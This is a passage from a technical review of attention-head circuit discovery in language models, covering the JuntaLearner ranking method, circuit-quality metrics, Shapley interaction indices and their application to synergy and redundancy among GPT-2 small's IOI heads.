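This average ranked the name movers above their backups in GPT-2 small. But the backups did not resemble the inactive backup in the preemption model. An inactive head would score zero, whereas these heads contributed substantially whether or not the experimenters froze the heads after them. Wang and colleagues had already identified both groups, so the comparison tests whether the score can rank known groups correctly, not whether it can find them.

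Estimating WISE for every head by random sampling takes too many runs in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore train an algorithm, JuntaLearner, to propose the sets most worth testing. (In computer science, a junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs.) It works as follows:

1. Give every head an inclusion score, starting at zero.
2. Draw several sets of $k$ heads. For each set, add random noise to the inclusion scores and take the $k$ highest, so that heads with higher scores appear more often but others still have a chance.
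3. For each set, choose none, half or all of the later heads at random as witnesses.
4. Patch the set on a batch of prompt pairs, with the witnesses frozen, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
5. Raise the inclusion scores of heads that make the drop larger and lower those of the rest. Picking the top $k$ is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation to calculate this update.
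6. Repeat with a smaller $k$ once the leading heads stop changing or the steps for that size run out.
7. Rank the heads by adding up their gradients over the whole run. The algorithm rescales the gradients at each step and caps each head's contribution, so that one lucky draw can't decide its rank.

The first $n$ heads in the ranking form the circuit of size $n$, so one training run gives circuits of every size.

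Starting with large sets lets the algorithm detect OR pairs, which single-head tests miss. For GPT-2 small, the set size $k$ goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. At the start of training, a random set of 20 heads contains both members of a given pair about 1.8% of the time, and their joint effect then raises both inclusion scores. The smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be in the same sets.

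The number of runs depends on the length of training and the size of each batch, not on the number of heads, so the method saves time only on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching of every head. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, training took two to eight times as long as exact patching.

JuntaLearner doesn't test conditions AC1, AC2 and AC3 as stated. It averages over witness sets, whereas AC2 requires only one that works. Its outcome is the size of the logit difference averaged over many prompt pairs, so there is no single event to which AC1 could apply. It also doesn't test minimality, which AC3 requires, and a head that adds nothing can still enter a large enough circuit. A high rank is therefore evidence that a head matters for the task in general, but it doesn't establish that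 the head caused any particular output.

### Does it find better circuits?

To compare circuits, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use three measures. Let $Y_S$ be the average logit difference when the heads in set $S$ take their corrupted values and all other heads recompute. For a circuit $C$ chosen from the set $A$ of all heads,

$$\text{kill}(C) = \frac{Y_\varnothing - Y_C}{Y_\varnothing - Y_A}, \qquad \text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{Y_{A \setminus C} - Y_A}{Y_\varnothing - Y_A}.$$

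Kill measures how much of the behaviour we lose by patching the circuit, and faithfulness measures how much remains when we patch all the other heads. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the intact model and −0.5 with every head patched. If patching the circuit reduces it to 0.5, kill is 3/4. If patching the other heads reduces it to 1.5, faithfulness is 2/4.

A circuit could have a high kill score because it contains heads that the model needs for almost everything. The third measure, net, is therefore the circuit's kill score on its own task, capped at 1, minus its average kill score on the other tasks. Any improvement on another task counts as zero.

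Vaidyanathan and colleagues average each measure over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which favours methods that find the important heads early. They usually calculated kill and net for circuits of 1 to 25 heads, and over that range a one-head circuit counts about 17 times as much as a 25-head circuit.

The experiments covered five tasks on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, fifteen model-task pairs in all. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated block of words and remembering which object is in which box. The experiments compared JuntaLearner with exact single-head patching, with EAP and EAP-IG, which are faster gradient-based approximations to single-head patching, and with MAttr, a recent method that learns circuits by patching everything outside them. "Signed" methods rank heads from most helpful to most harmful, and "unsigned"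 methods rank them by the size of their effect in either direction.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net on any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Single-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Single-head patching, unsigned | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
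| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

With its default settings, JuntaLearner's kill score is only 0.01 better than that of signed single-head patching. The choice between signed and unsigned ranking matters far more, changing single-head patching's score by 0.08. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues pooled the five tasks on Llama, default JuntaLearner beat all the attribution baselines and was faster than exact patching.

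The tuned scores are harder to interpret. For each model-task pair, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried between 24 and 76 configurations and kept the highest score for each of kill, faithfulness and net. The best of several dozen attempts will look good partly by luck. The three scores may also come from three different circuits, so one circuit may not achieve all three. The default is a fairer comparison, although its settings were also the ones that did best on these same five tasks.

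The results also depend on what each method trains for. MAttr patches everything outside the circuit during training, which is also how faithfulness is measured, and it beat JuntaLearner's default on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen pairs. JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, as the kill metric does, and its default beat MAttr on kill in twelve. On a separate public benchmark of twelve pairs, an untuned run of JuntaLearner again had better average kill and net scores. On faithfulness, MAttr did better on a summary that gives small circuits the most weight, while JuntaLearner did much better on one that also penalises a circuit for exceeding the intact model's logit difference.

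None of the three default configurations freezes any heads, so their results are not evidence for witness sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 572 training runs to estimate what freezing adds. The figures below are the model's estimated changes, each divided by the standard deviation of the estimate, so a figure near zero could easily be noise.

| Change in training | Model | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
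|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze all eligible heads instead of none | GPT-2 small | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | −1.8 | −2.5 | +0.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Use shrinking sets instead of single heads | GPT-2 small | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

Freezing lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, but only by about half a standard deviation. On Qwen3, it clearly reduced faithfulness and may have improved the net score. Configurations with frozen heads had the highest net scores on all five Qwen3 tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest this could mean that the model has many backup heads with several functions, but they did not investigate further. Training on sets of heads seems to help a little everywhere, though each estimate is within one standard deviation of zero.

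### Why a better causal ranking may not raise the score

Freezing later heads puts the name movers above their backups but does not improve the circuits. One reason is that kill and faithfulness are measured with every unpatched head free to respond, so a backup can take over, whereas freezing prevents this.

The preemption model shows how much this matters. On the corrupted prompt, all of its variables are 0. The six possible circuits of one or two heads score as follows:

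| Circuit | Kill | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 |
| Upstream | 1 | 0 |
| Primary and backup | 1 | 0 |
| Upstream and primary | 1 | 1 |
| Upstream and backup | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the primary head for the backup never changes either score. The last row is the most surprising, because the backup did nothing in the original run. But to measure this circuit's faithfulness, we patch the primary head, which activates the backup, and the backup then produces the correct answer. So a method that correctly identifies the primary head scores no better on these measures than one that picks the backup.

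Freezing can even lower the kill score. With nothing frozen, the upstream head ranks first, and the one-head circuit has a kill score of 1. Freezing every later head removes the upstream head's effect, so the primary head ranks first and the kill score falls to 0. Small circuits count most in the summary, so this mistake would lower the summary score substantially. Something similar may explain the lower kill scores with frozen heads, although nobody has checked which heads changed rank.

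Kill is the right measure for disabling a behaviour, and the upstream head is the right target. Finding out which head produced the answer requires a benchmark in which that head is known in advance, such as a small network with a built-in backup. *Slaying the Hydra* comes closest to this by comparing the name movers with their backups, but the comparison covers only one task in one small model.

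## How do Shapley interactions express synergy and redundancy?

Kill and faithfulness each give a whole set of heads one score, so they don't show whether the heads in the set depend on one another or could replace one another. We can find out by comparing the scores of different subsets. Game theorists have worked on a similar problem since 1953, when Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its players. Here the players are the attention heads under study. The coalition value $v(S)$ of a set $S$ of these heads is the behaviour score (the logit difference, for example) when the heads in $S$ run normally and the other heads under study are ablated.

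### The Shapley value and the interaction index

Suppose we start with every head under study ablated and restore the heads one at a time in a random order. Each head changes the score by some amount when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. For $n$ heads in a set $N$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup i) - v(T)\big].$$

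Here $T$ is the set of heads already restored when head $i$ returns, and the fraction is the probability of that set. The Shapley values of all the heads add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so they divide up the whole behaviour. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) notes that only the Shapley value does this and also meets three other conditions: heads that contribute equally get equal values, a head that never changes the score gets zero, and adding two games together adds their values.

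Take the earlier pair of partly redundant heads, which give a logit difference of 3 with either one and 3.5 with both. Each has a Shapley value of 1.75, which is half the total, although ablating it costs only 0.5. However, two heads that produce 3.5 together and nothing separately also have Shapley values of 1.75 each. To tell these pairs apart, we need to know how much one head's contribution changes when the other is present. In the context of a set $T$ of other heads, the change is

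$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup ij) - v(T \cup i) - v(T \cup j) + v(T).$$

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, a paper on a software library for these calculations, read a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. The pairwise Shapley interaction index averages $\Delta_{ij}$ over all contexts:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus ij} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T).$$

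These weights sum to the same total for each context size. With two heads, the only context is the empty set, so the index is $\Delta_{12}(\varnothing)$.

| Pair of heads | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 |
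| Partly redundant | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2.5 |

The interaction INT in activation patching is the same calculation with two players, the patched head and everything that bypasses it.

### Why published signs disagree

Many experiments measure the damage from removing heads instead of the value of having them, and this reverses the sign. The cross-interaction xINT, for example, is +1 for an OR pair, because only removing both heads does any damage. In an AND pair, removing either head does 1 unit of damage and so does removing both, so the joint damage is less than the sum of the separate damages. In general, if $D$ is the damage to the intact model, then

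$$D(ij) - D(i) - D(j) = -\Delta_{ij}(N \setminus ij).$$

The extra damage from ablating the name movers and their backups together therefore indicates redundancy. The cross-interaction of −2.52 between the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads is also a difference in damage, so it is +2.52 in terms of coalition values.

The sign of the interaction also depends on whether the heads help or hinder the behaviour. Suppose two heads each lower the logit difference by 1, and also lower it by 1 together. They duplicate each other, but the interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1. In a model of house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that features had negative effects but positive interactions when the predicted price was below average, and they interpreted the features as substitutes. A positive score between two negative name movers could therefore mean that either one can replace the other. The pair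 still counts as synergistic if synergy means adding more together than separately, so we need to check the signs of the individual effects before drawing conclusions about the mechanism.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, define the coalition value of attention heads as the negative logit difference, so lower is better. They also reverse the signs in the formula for $\Delta_{ij}$, so a positive result still means synergy, but putting their coalition values into the standard formula would reverse every sign. For each pair, they report the magnitudes of the most positive and most negative values of $\Delta_{ij}$ across all contexts. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measure interactions between words in a language model's input and keep only their magnitude.

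| Measure | AND pair | OR pair | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | +1 | −1 | Positive means synergy |
| INT | +1 | −1 | Positive means synergy |
| xINT (joint damage minus separate damages) | −1 | +1 | Positive means redundancy |
| Joint damage divided by the sum of separate damages | 0.5 | Infinite | Above 1 means redundancy |
| Synergy and redundancy scores of Aghilar and colleagues | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Two scores, neither below zero |
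| Interaction size of Singhvi and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Doesn't separate synergy from redundancy |

The table assumes that the heads help the behaviour. For the Shapley interaction index, switching from value to damage changes only the sign, because the index gives small and large contexts equal weight. For some other indices, the switch changes more than the sign.

### Möbius coefficients and higher-order effects

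Three heads may produce something that no two of them can. Möbius coefficients, which game theorists also call Harsanyi dividends, separate such effects by the exact set of heads responsible:

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} a(R).$$

The coefficient $a(S)$ is what the heads in $S$ contribute jointly beyond what their smaller subsets account for. An AND pair has a single non-zero coefficient, $a(12) = 1$. An OR pair has $a(1) = a(2) = 1$ and $a(12) = -1$, and the negative coefficient corrects for counting the same contribution twice. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) uses these coefficients to describe the Shapley value more simply, as splitting each $a(S)$ equally among the heads in $S$. In the OR pair, each head gets $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

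Every possible set of heads has its own coefficient, so researchers usually report only those for single heads and pairs. Three common indices differ in how they treat the coefficients of larger sets.

The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $a(S)/(|S|-1)$ for every larger set $S$ that contains it. If three heads are worth 1 together and 0 in any smaller combination, each of the three pairs receives ½. The pairs add up to 1.5, although the three heads together are worth only 1.

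The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, avoids this by requiring the scores to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. We first choose a maximum order, the size of the largest sets to report. The score of a smaller set is its own Möbius coefficient. The score of a set of the maximum size is its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of each larger set that contains it. When the maximum is two, each pair in the example receives ⅓.

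*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses the scores that best reproduce all the coalition values. It estimates each coalition's value by adding up the scores of every head and pair within it, and minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors. The estimate must be exact when no heads are present and when all of them are. In the same example, each pair receives ½ and each single head −⅙, so the total is 1.

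When the maximum order is two, the pair scores of all three indices are averages of $\Delta_{ij}(T)$, and differ only in how they weight the contexts. With ten heads under study, eight others may be present or absent:

| Index | Weight when no others are present | When four are present | When all eight are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order two | 20% | 11% | 2% |
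| Faith-Shap, maximum order two | 5% | 15% | 5% |

Ablating a pair of heads in the otherwise intact model tests only the context in the last column. All three indices mostly reflect contexts in which several other heads are also ablated, and Shapley-Taylor gives the most weight to the contexts furthest from normal operation.

The choice of index can even change the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people working on a task that requires at least two of them. A group of two or more earns 1 per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in it. The pair interaction is +0.1 under Shapley-Taylor, zero under the Shapley interaction index and −0.091 under Faith-Shap. Tsai and colleagues think it should be close to −0.1, because once two others are at work, each person lowers what another can add by that much. But the second person also makes the work possible, which is a real synergy.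 The indices weight this synergy differently, so we shouldn't compare signs between studies that used different indices.

### The three-way XOR theorem

Aghilar and colleagues argue that a signed score for each pair is the wrong kind of output, however we calculate it. Their example is a three-way XOR (exclusive or), which takes three inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. They assume a model that computes this perfectly, and they replace each missing input with a 0 or 1 chosen at random with equal probability. If any input is missing, the output is also equally likely to be 0 or 1.

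The loss is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Its average is ½ if any input is missing and 0 if all three are present. We define a coalition's value as the amount by which it reduces the average loss, so the value is ½ for all three inputs together and 0 for every smaller set. The only non-zero Möbius coefficient is $a(123) = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

Their theorem implies that the Shapley interaction index gives each pair +¼ or −¼, while Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair zero. They conclude that an index must either omit the three-way effect or misrepresent it as a set of pair effects.

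The size of ¼ is correct for inputs 1 and 2, because it is the average of $\Delta_{12}$ over two contexts, each with weight ½. $\Delta_{12}$ is 0 without input 3 and $\tfrac{1}{2} - 0 - 0 + 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ with it.

The negative sign arises instead because Aghilar and colleagues applied the index to the model's prediction but calculated their own synergy score from the loss. Adding the last input moves the prediction from ½ to 1 if the correct answer is 1, and from ½ to 0 if it is 0. In the second case, the index is −¼, which looks like redundancy although no input can replace another. If we calculate both the index and the synergy score from the reduction in loss, the index is always +¼. A logit difference also avoids this problem if it always compares the correct answer with a wrong one.

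The claim about zeros holds only if the maximum order is three or more, as the formulas from the original papers show:

| Index | Each input | Each pair | The triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 7/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order two | 0 | 1/6 | – | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order three | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order two | −1/12 | 1/4 | – | 1/2 |
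| Faith-Shap, maximum order three | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With a maximum order of three, the pairs correctly receive zero because the triple receives the whole ½. With a maximum order of two, neither index gives the pairs zero. So no single setting of these indices erases the effect. A researcher would miss the effect only by calculating the scores up to order three and then ignoring the triple.

The experiments are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on XOR, added up the sizes of their own scores for a pair, and divided the sum by the size of the pair's interaction index. The ratio was about 411 for both the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap, and about 320 for Shapley-Taylor. If their synergy score is ½ and the index is ¼, the ratio should be 2. A ratio of 411 would require a pair index of about 0.001. Perhaps index values of +¼ and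 −¼ cancelled when averaged over inputs, but then the large ratio is weak evidence about what the index can represent.

### What one number per pair leaves out

A narrower version of the claim is true, and Aghilar and colleagues themselves describe the theorem as a failure in one minimal example, not a universal impossibility. Compare the XOR game with a second game in which each pair of inputs adds 1/6 and there is no three-way effect:

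| Game | Value of one input | Value of two | Value of three | Shapley-Taylor score of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Each pair adds 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

With a maximum order of two, Shapley-Taylor gives both games the same scores, including zero for each single input. Yet removing one input destroys the whole effect in the first game and leaves a third of it in the second. Faith-Shap tells these two games apart but can't distinguish some others. Enouen and Liu prove that Faith-Shap's scores up to a given order can reliably answer every question about a class of functions only if those functions contain no higher-order interactions.

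Averaging over contexts loses information as well. Suppose there are three heads and any two are enough for the correct answer. If the third head is absent, the first two are an AND pair, with $\Delta_{12} = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$. If the third is present, they are an OR pair, with $\Delta_{12} = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero, and so does Faith-Shap with a maximum order of two. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this example against the Shapley interaction index, since a score of zero suggests that the heads don't interact. Their own index gives each pair +⅓, which is also misleading. We can remove any one head from the intact model without losing the answer, but a researcher who saw only the +⅓ would expect both heads in a pair to be necessary.

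Aghilar and colleagues propose using the extremes instead of the average. For each head, they find the smallest and largest improvements in score from restoring it in any context, and the improvement from restoring it alone. The smallest improvement is the head's uniqueness $U$. Redundancy $R$ is the improvement from restoring the head alone minus the smallest improvement, and synergy $S$ is the largest improvement minus the improvement from restoring the head alone. Each head in an AND pair has $(U, R, S) = (0, 0, 1)$ and each head in an OR pair has $(0, 1, 0)$, although their Shapley values are all ½. The separate synergy and redundancy scores for pairs work well in the any-two-of-three example, because both are 1.

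But these scores don't solve the problem of higher-order effects. Each input to the three-way XOR has the profile (0, 0, ½), but so does each head in an AND pair worth ½, so we can't tell from the profile how many heads have to work together, or which ones. A score based on extremes may also depend on a single unusual context out of hundreds. Plotting $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ against the number of other heads present would be more informative, because it would show both the reversal in the any-two-of-three example and the size of the interaction in the intact model.

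### The ablation value is part of the game

The coalition value depends on what replaces a missing head, so the interaction between two heads in the same network can change sign when the replacement changes. Suppose two heads each output 2, and a later layer gives the correct answer if their sum is at least 3. If we ablate a head by setting its output to 0, one intact head gives a sum of 2, which is too small. The heads are then an AND pair, with an interaction of +1. If we instead set an ablated head to its average output, and this average is 1 for each head, one intact head gives a sum of 3, which is enough. With both heads ablated the sum is only 2, so the heads are an OR pair, with an interaction of −1.

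The XOR result also depends on replacing missing inputs with coin flips. If we replace them with 0 instead and all three actual inputs are 1, each single input has a Möbius coefficient of 1, each pair has −2 and the triple has 4, so the effect is no longer purely three-way. Aghilar and colleagues accept that the replacement distribution defines what they measure. When they switched between two such distributions in experiments on small datasets, their redundancy and synergy scores changed by about 0.1 on average.

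Another option is to replace missing inputs with values that are likely given the inputs still present. Enouen and Liu prefer this because it respects correlations in the data, but it can create redundancy that isn't in the model. Suppose two inputs are always equal and the model reads only the first. If the first is missing, we can infer it from the second, so the two inputs look like an OR pair. With independent replacements, the second input would get no credit. Independent replacements are therefore better for finding which components a network uses, even though they sometimes put the network in a state it wouldn't normally reach.

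### Cost and estimation

Calculating any of these indices exactly requires the value of every coalition, but those values are enough to calculate every index at every order. Ten heads form 1,024 coalitions. Aghilar and colleagues evaluated all of them in GPT-2 small, with 30 prompts for each of five random seeds, in about 21 minutes on one processor. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 67 million coalitions, which would take about 2.6 years at the same speed, so exact calculation for all 144 heads is infeasible.

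Measuring pairs in one fixed context takes much less compute. Ablating each of the 144 heads and each of the 10,296 pairs in the intact model takes 10,441 runs per prompt, including the intact run. Including triples would add 487,344 runs.

We can estimate the average over contexts by sampling them. For Shapley-Taylor, Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest drawing random orders of the players and calculating each $\Delta_{ij}$ with the players that come before both $i$ and $j$ as the context. For 144 heads, one order gives one sample for every pair and also takes 10,441 runs, because pairs share many of the same coalitions. A hundred orders take about a million runs, or 17 minutes per prompt at a thousand runs a second. If a pair's $\Delta_{ij}$ has a standard deviation of 1 logit across contexts, the standard error of its average over a hundred orders is 0.1 logits.

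That may be accurate enough for one pair, but not for a search over all of them. If no pair interacted, about 500 of the 10,296 would still appear to interact at the usual 5% significance level. A researcher who reports only the strongest pairs should recheck them with new samples.

We can instead estimate Faith-Shap by regression, where each sampled coalition provides information about many pairs. But a regression with a term for every head and every pair has 10,441 unknowns, including the constant, so it needs at least that many coalitions unless we assume that most interactions are zero.

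Random replacement values also add noise. Aghilar and colleagues use the same replacements for all four terms of $\Delta_{ij}$, which cancels much of it. They report a median 886-fold reduction in variance for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. But the method they compared it with drew a different context for each term, although the formula requires all four terms to share one context. The heads' ablation values were also fixed averages, so there was no replacement noise to cancel. The factor of 886 therefore reflects the weak comparison, not a saving over ordinary sampling.

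The shapiq library, by Muschalik and colleagues, implements most of these calculations. It accepts any function that assigns a number to each coalition, so it works with attention heads as well as input features. It can calculate 18 indices and related quantities exactly, and it includes seven sampling methods for interactions. Muschalik and colleagues also published the value of every coalition in test games of up to 16 players, which require at most 65,536 evaluations each. In their tests, the best sampling method depended on the application, so it would be sensible to try several on a small group of heads where the exact answer is known.

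Another way to save computation is to select a few important players and calculate exact interactions among them, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did for words in a text. Selecting attention heads by ablating them one at a time is risky because it misses fully redundant heads. Selecting them by Shapley value is safer because each head in an OR pair receives half the credit.

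## What have interaction measurements found among real heads?

Aghilar and colleagues measured the value of all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads from GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Any Shapley interaction index can be calculated from these values, but they calculated the indices only for small networks trained on artificial data. For pairs of heads, they report their own synergy and redundancy scores, each taken from the most extreme of the pair's 256 contexts.

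### Ten heads in every combination

The ten heads were the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, one induction head (5.5), one duplicate-token head (3.0) and one previous-token head (4.11). Aghilar and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over 30 prompts with unrelated names. The table gives mean scores, in logits, for pairs from several combinations of classes. The last two columns come from a second experiment with 26 heads.

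| Classes | Synergy (10 heads) | Redundancy (10 heads) | Synergy (26 heads) | Redundancy (26 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Name-mover and S-inhibition | 0.203 | 0.166 | 0.419 | 0.110 |
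| Induction and name-mover | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.314 | 0.124 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

The clearest ten-head results fit the roles that Wang and colleagues proposed. S-inhibition heads pass on the signal that induction heads produce, so each is of little use without the other, and we would expect synergy and hardly any redundancy. Duplicate-token and induction heads signal the repeated name by different routes, so we would expect redundancy. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 did not reinforce each other in any of the 256 contexts.

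Heads 3.0 and 5.5 are only partly redundant, however. With the other nine heads ablated, restoring 3.0 raises the logit difference by 0.320, and restoring 5.5 raises it by 0.369. Since the overlap is at most 0.226, restoring both must raise it by at least 0.320 + 0.369 − 0.226 = 0.463. The ten heads include only one pair of this kind, so it is weak evidence about the two classes in general.

Some of the paper's descriptions don't match its numbers. One caption describes pairs within the name-mover and S-inhibition classes as redundancy-dominated, and an appendix reports that this prediction held, but both classes score higher for synergy than for redundancy. The appendix also lists heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with a synergy score 0.193 above its redundancy score. The average gap for the four induction and S-inhibition pairs, which include this one, is 0.380. The highest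 gap can't be lower than the average, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

Even if the extreme values were correct, they would not justify the word "dominated", because two name movers could have a synergy score of 0.272 from one unusual context and be redundant in the other 255. The Shapley interaction index would show which kind of interaction is more typical, and the data for calculating it already exist.

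### Scores for single heads

Aghilar and colleagues also calculated uniqueness, redundancy and synergy scores for each head over its 512 contexts. Uniqueness, the smallest improvement from restoring the head, is positive for the four S-inhibition heads, the induction head and the duplicate-token head, ranging from 0.135 to 0.366. So on average over the prompts, restoring any one of these six heads helps, regardless of the state of the other nine. This is stronger evidence that they matter than an ablation in one context could give.

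Head 9.6 has a uniqueness of −1.214, so restoring it makes the model much worse at the task in at least one context. Aghilar and colleagues interpret this as backup name mover behaviour and cite Wang and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues list 9.6 as a primary name mover. None of the ten heads is a documented backup, so this experiment can't support the paper's claim to separate redundant backups from synergistic pairs.

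The negative score may instead reflect heads outside the ten, which Aghilar and colleagues appear to have left running. Restoring head 8.6 with the other heads under study ablated adds 0.467 in the ten-head experiment but 0.017 in the 26-head experiment. If they had ablated every other head in the model both times, the two figures should have been about the same. Backup heads could therefore have taken over when 9.6 was ablated, and negative name movers could have counteracted it when it was restored. This would fit the earlier noising result, in which corrupting 9.6 improved the average logit difference.

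Aghilar and colleagues' main finding from the single-head scores is that activation patching barely detects heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11, which contribute through interactions. They base this on how little each head adds when the other nine are ablated (−0.052, −0.235 and −0.020). But those nine include all the S-inhibition heads, without which a name mover gets little information about which name to avoid. Denoising, which supplies the head's clean value directly, ranked 9.9 first and 10.0 third in the earlier experiment. These two name movers are therefore hard to detect only when their outputs are recomputed without the heads they depend on.

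The same problem can make redundant heads look synergistic. Take the overdetermination model, where an upstream head c activates both a and b, and either is enough for the correct answer. Restoring a has the following effects:

| Heads already running | Score without a | Score with a | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b and c | 1 | 1 | 0 |

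The smallest improvement is 0, and restoring a alone also adds 0, so uniqueness and redundancy are both 0. The largest improvement is 1, so synergy is 1. Head b has the same scores. The two heads are interchangeable, but their single-head scores are purely synergistic because neither head does anything until c is running. With c running, $\Delta_{ab} = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, which correctly gives the pair a redundancy score of 1 and a synergy score of 0. Pair scores are therefore a better guide to redundancy for heads late in a circuit.

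### The larger set of heads

Aghilar and colleagues say their second experiment covers the full 26-head IOI circuit, but their list of heads differs from that of Wang and colleagues. It leaves out three documented backups (9.7, 10.2 and 11.9) and adds 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6. It also labels 10.10, another documented backup, as a name mover.

Induction and S-inhibition heads again have the highest synergy of the combinations in the table, but other results change. Duplicate-token and induction heads, now represented by 12 pairs, show nearly as much synergy as redundancy. Name-mover pairs and S-inhibition pairs now lean slightly towards redundancy, which matches the caption for the smaller experiment. Overall, synergy exceeds redundancy in 204 of 325 pairs (63%), compared with 35 of 45 (78%) among the ten heads.

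Comparing name movers with their backups would be most useful, but the table of class averages has no row for the heads labelled as backups. The closest evidence is the average for pairs of name movers, because three of the six pairs link head 10.10 to a primary name mover. Those three pairs could explain why the average leans towards redundancy, but so could the larger number of contexts.

If the 26-head experiment sampled coalitions instead of measuring all 67 million, the highest scores it found may be lower than the true extremes, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable. Aghilar and colleagues tested other replacement values only on tabular and image data. Since the choice of replacement value can reverse the sign of an interaction, the head results would be more convincing if they held for more than one kind of ablation.

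### Measuring interactions with a known group of heads

Researchers can look for redundancy without testing every coalition. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), by Hang Chen and colleagues, classifies dependencies in a circuit as AND, OR and ADDER gates. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so noising and denoising give the same result and the interaction is zero. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, standard circuit discovery can omit OR-like paths, and Chen and colleagues recover them by combining noising with denoising. But neither technique reliably detects a backup that is inactive in the intact model.

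*Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes removing a known group of primary heads and measuring how much each other head's effect grows. Let $P$ be the primary heads and $u$ a candidate backup. Write $z_A$ for the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary when the heads in set $A$ are ablated. The candidate's score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = E\big(z_P - z_{P \cup u}\big) - E\big(z_\varnothing - z_u\big).$$

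The first term measures the effect of ablating $u$ after removing the primaries, and the second measures its effect in the intact model. The function $E$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$E(v) = \sum_k p_k (v_k - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_k p_k v_k,$$

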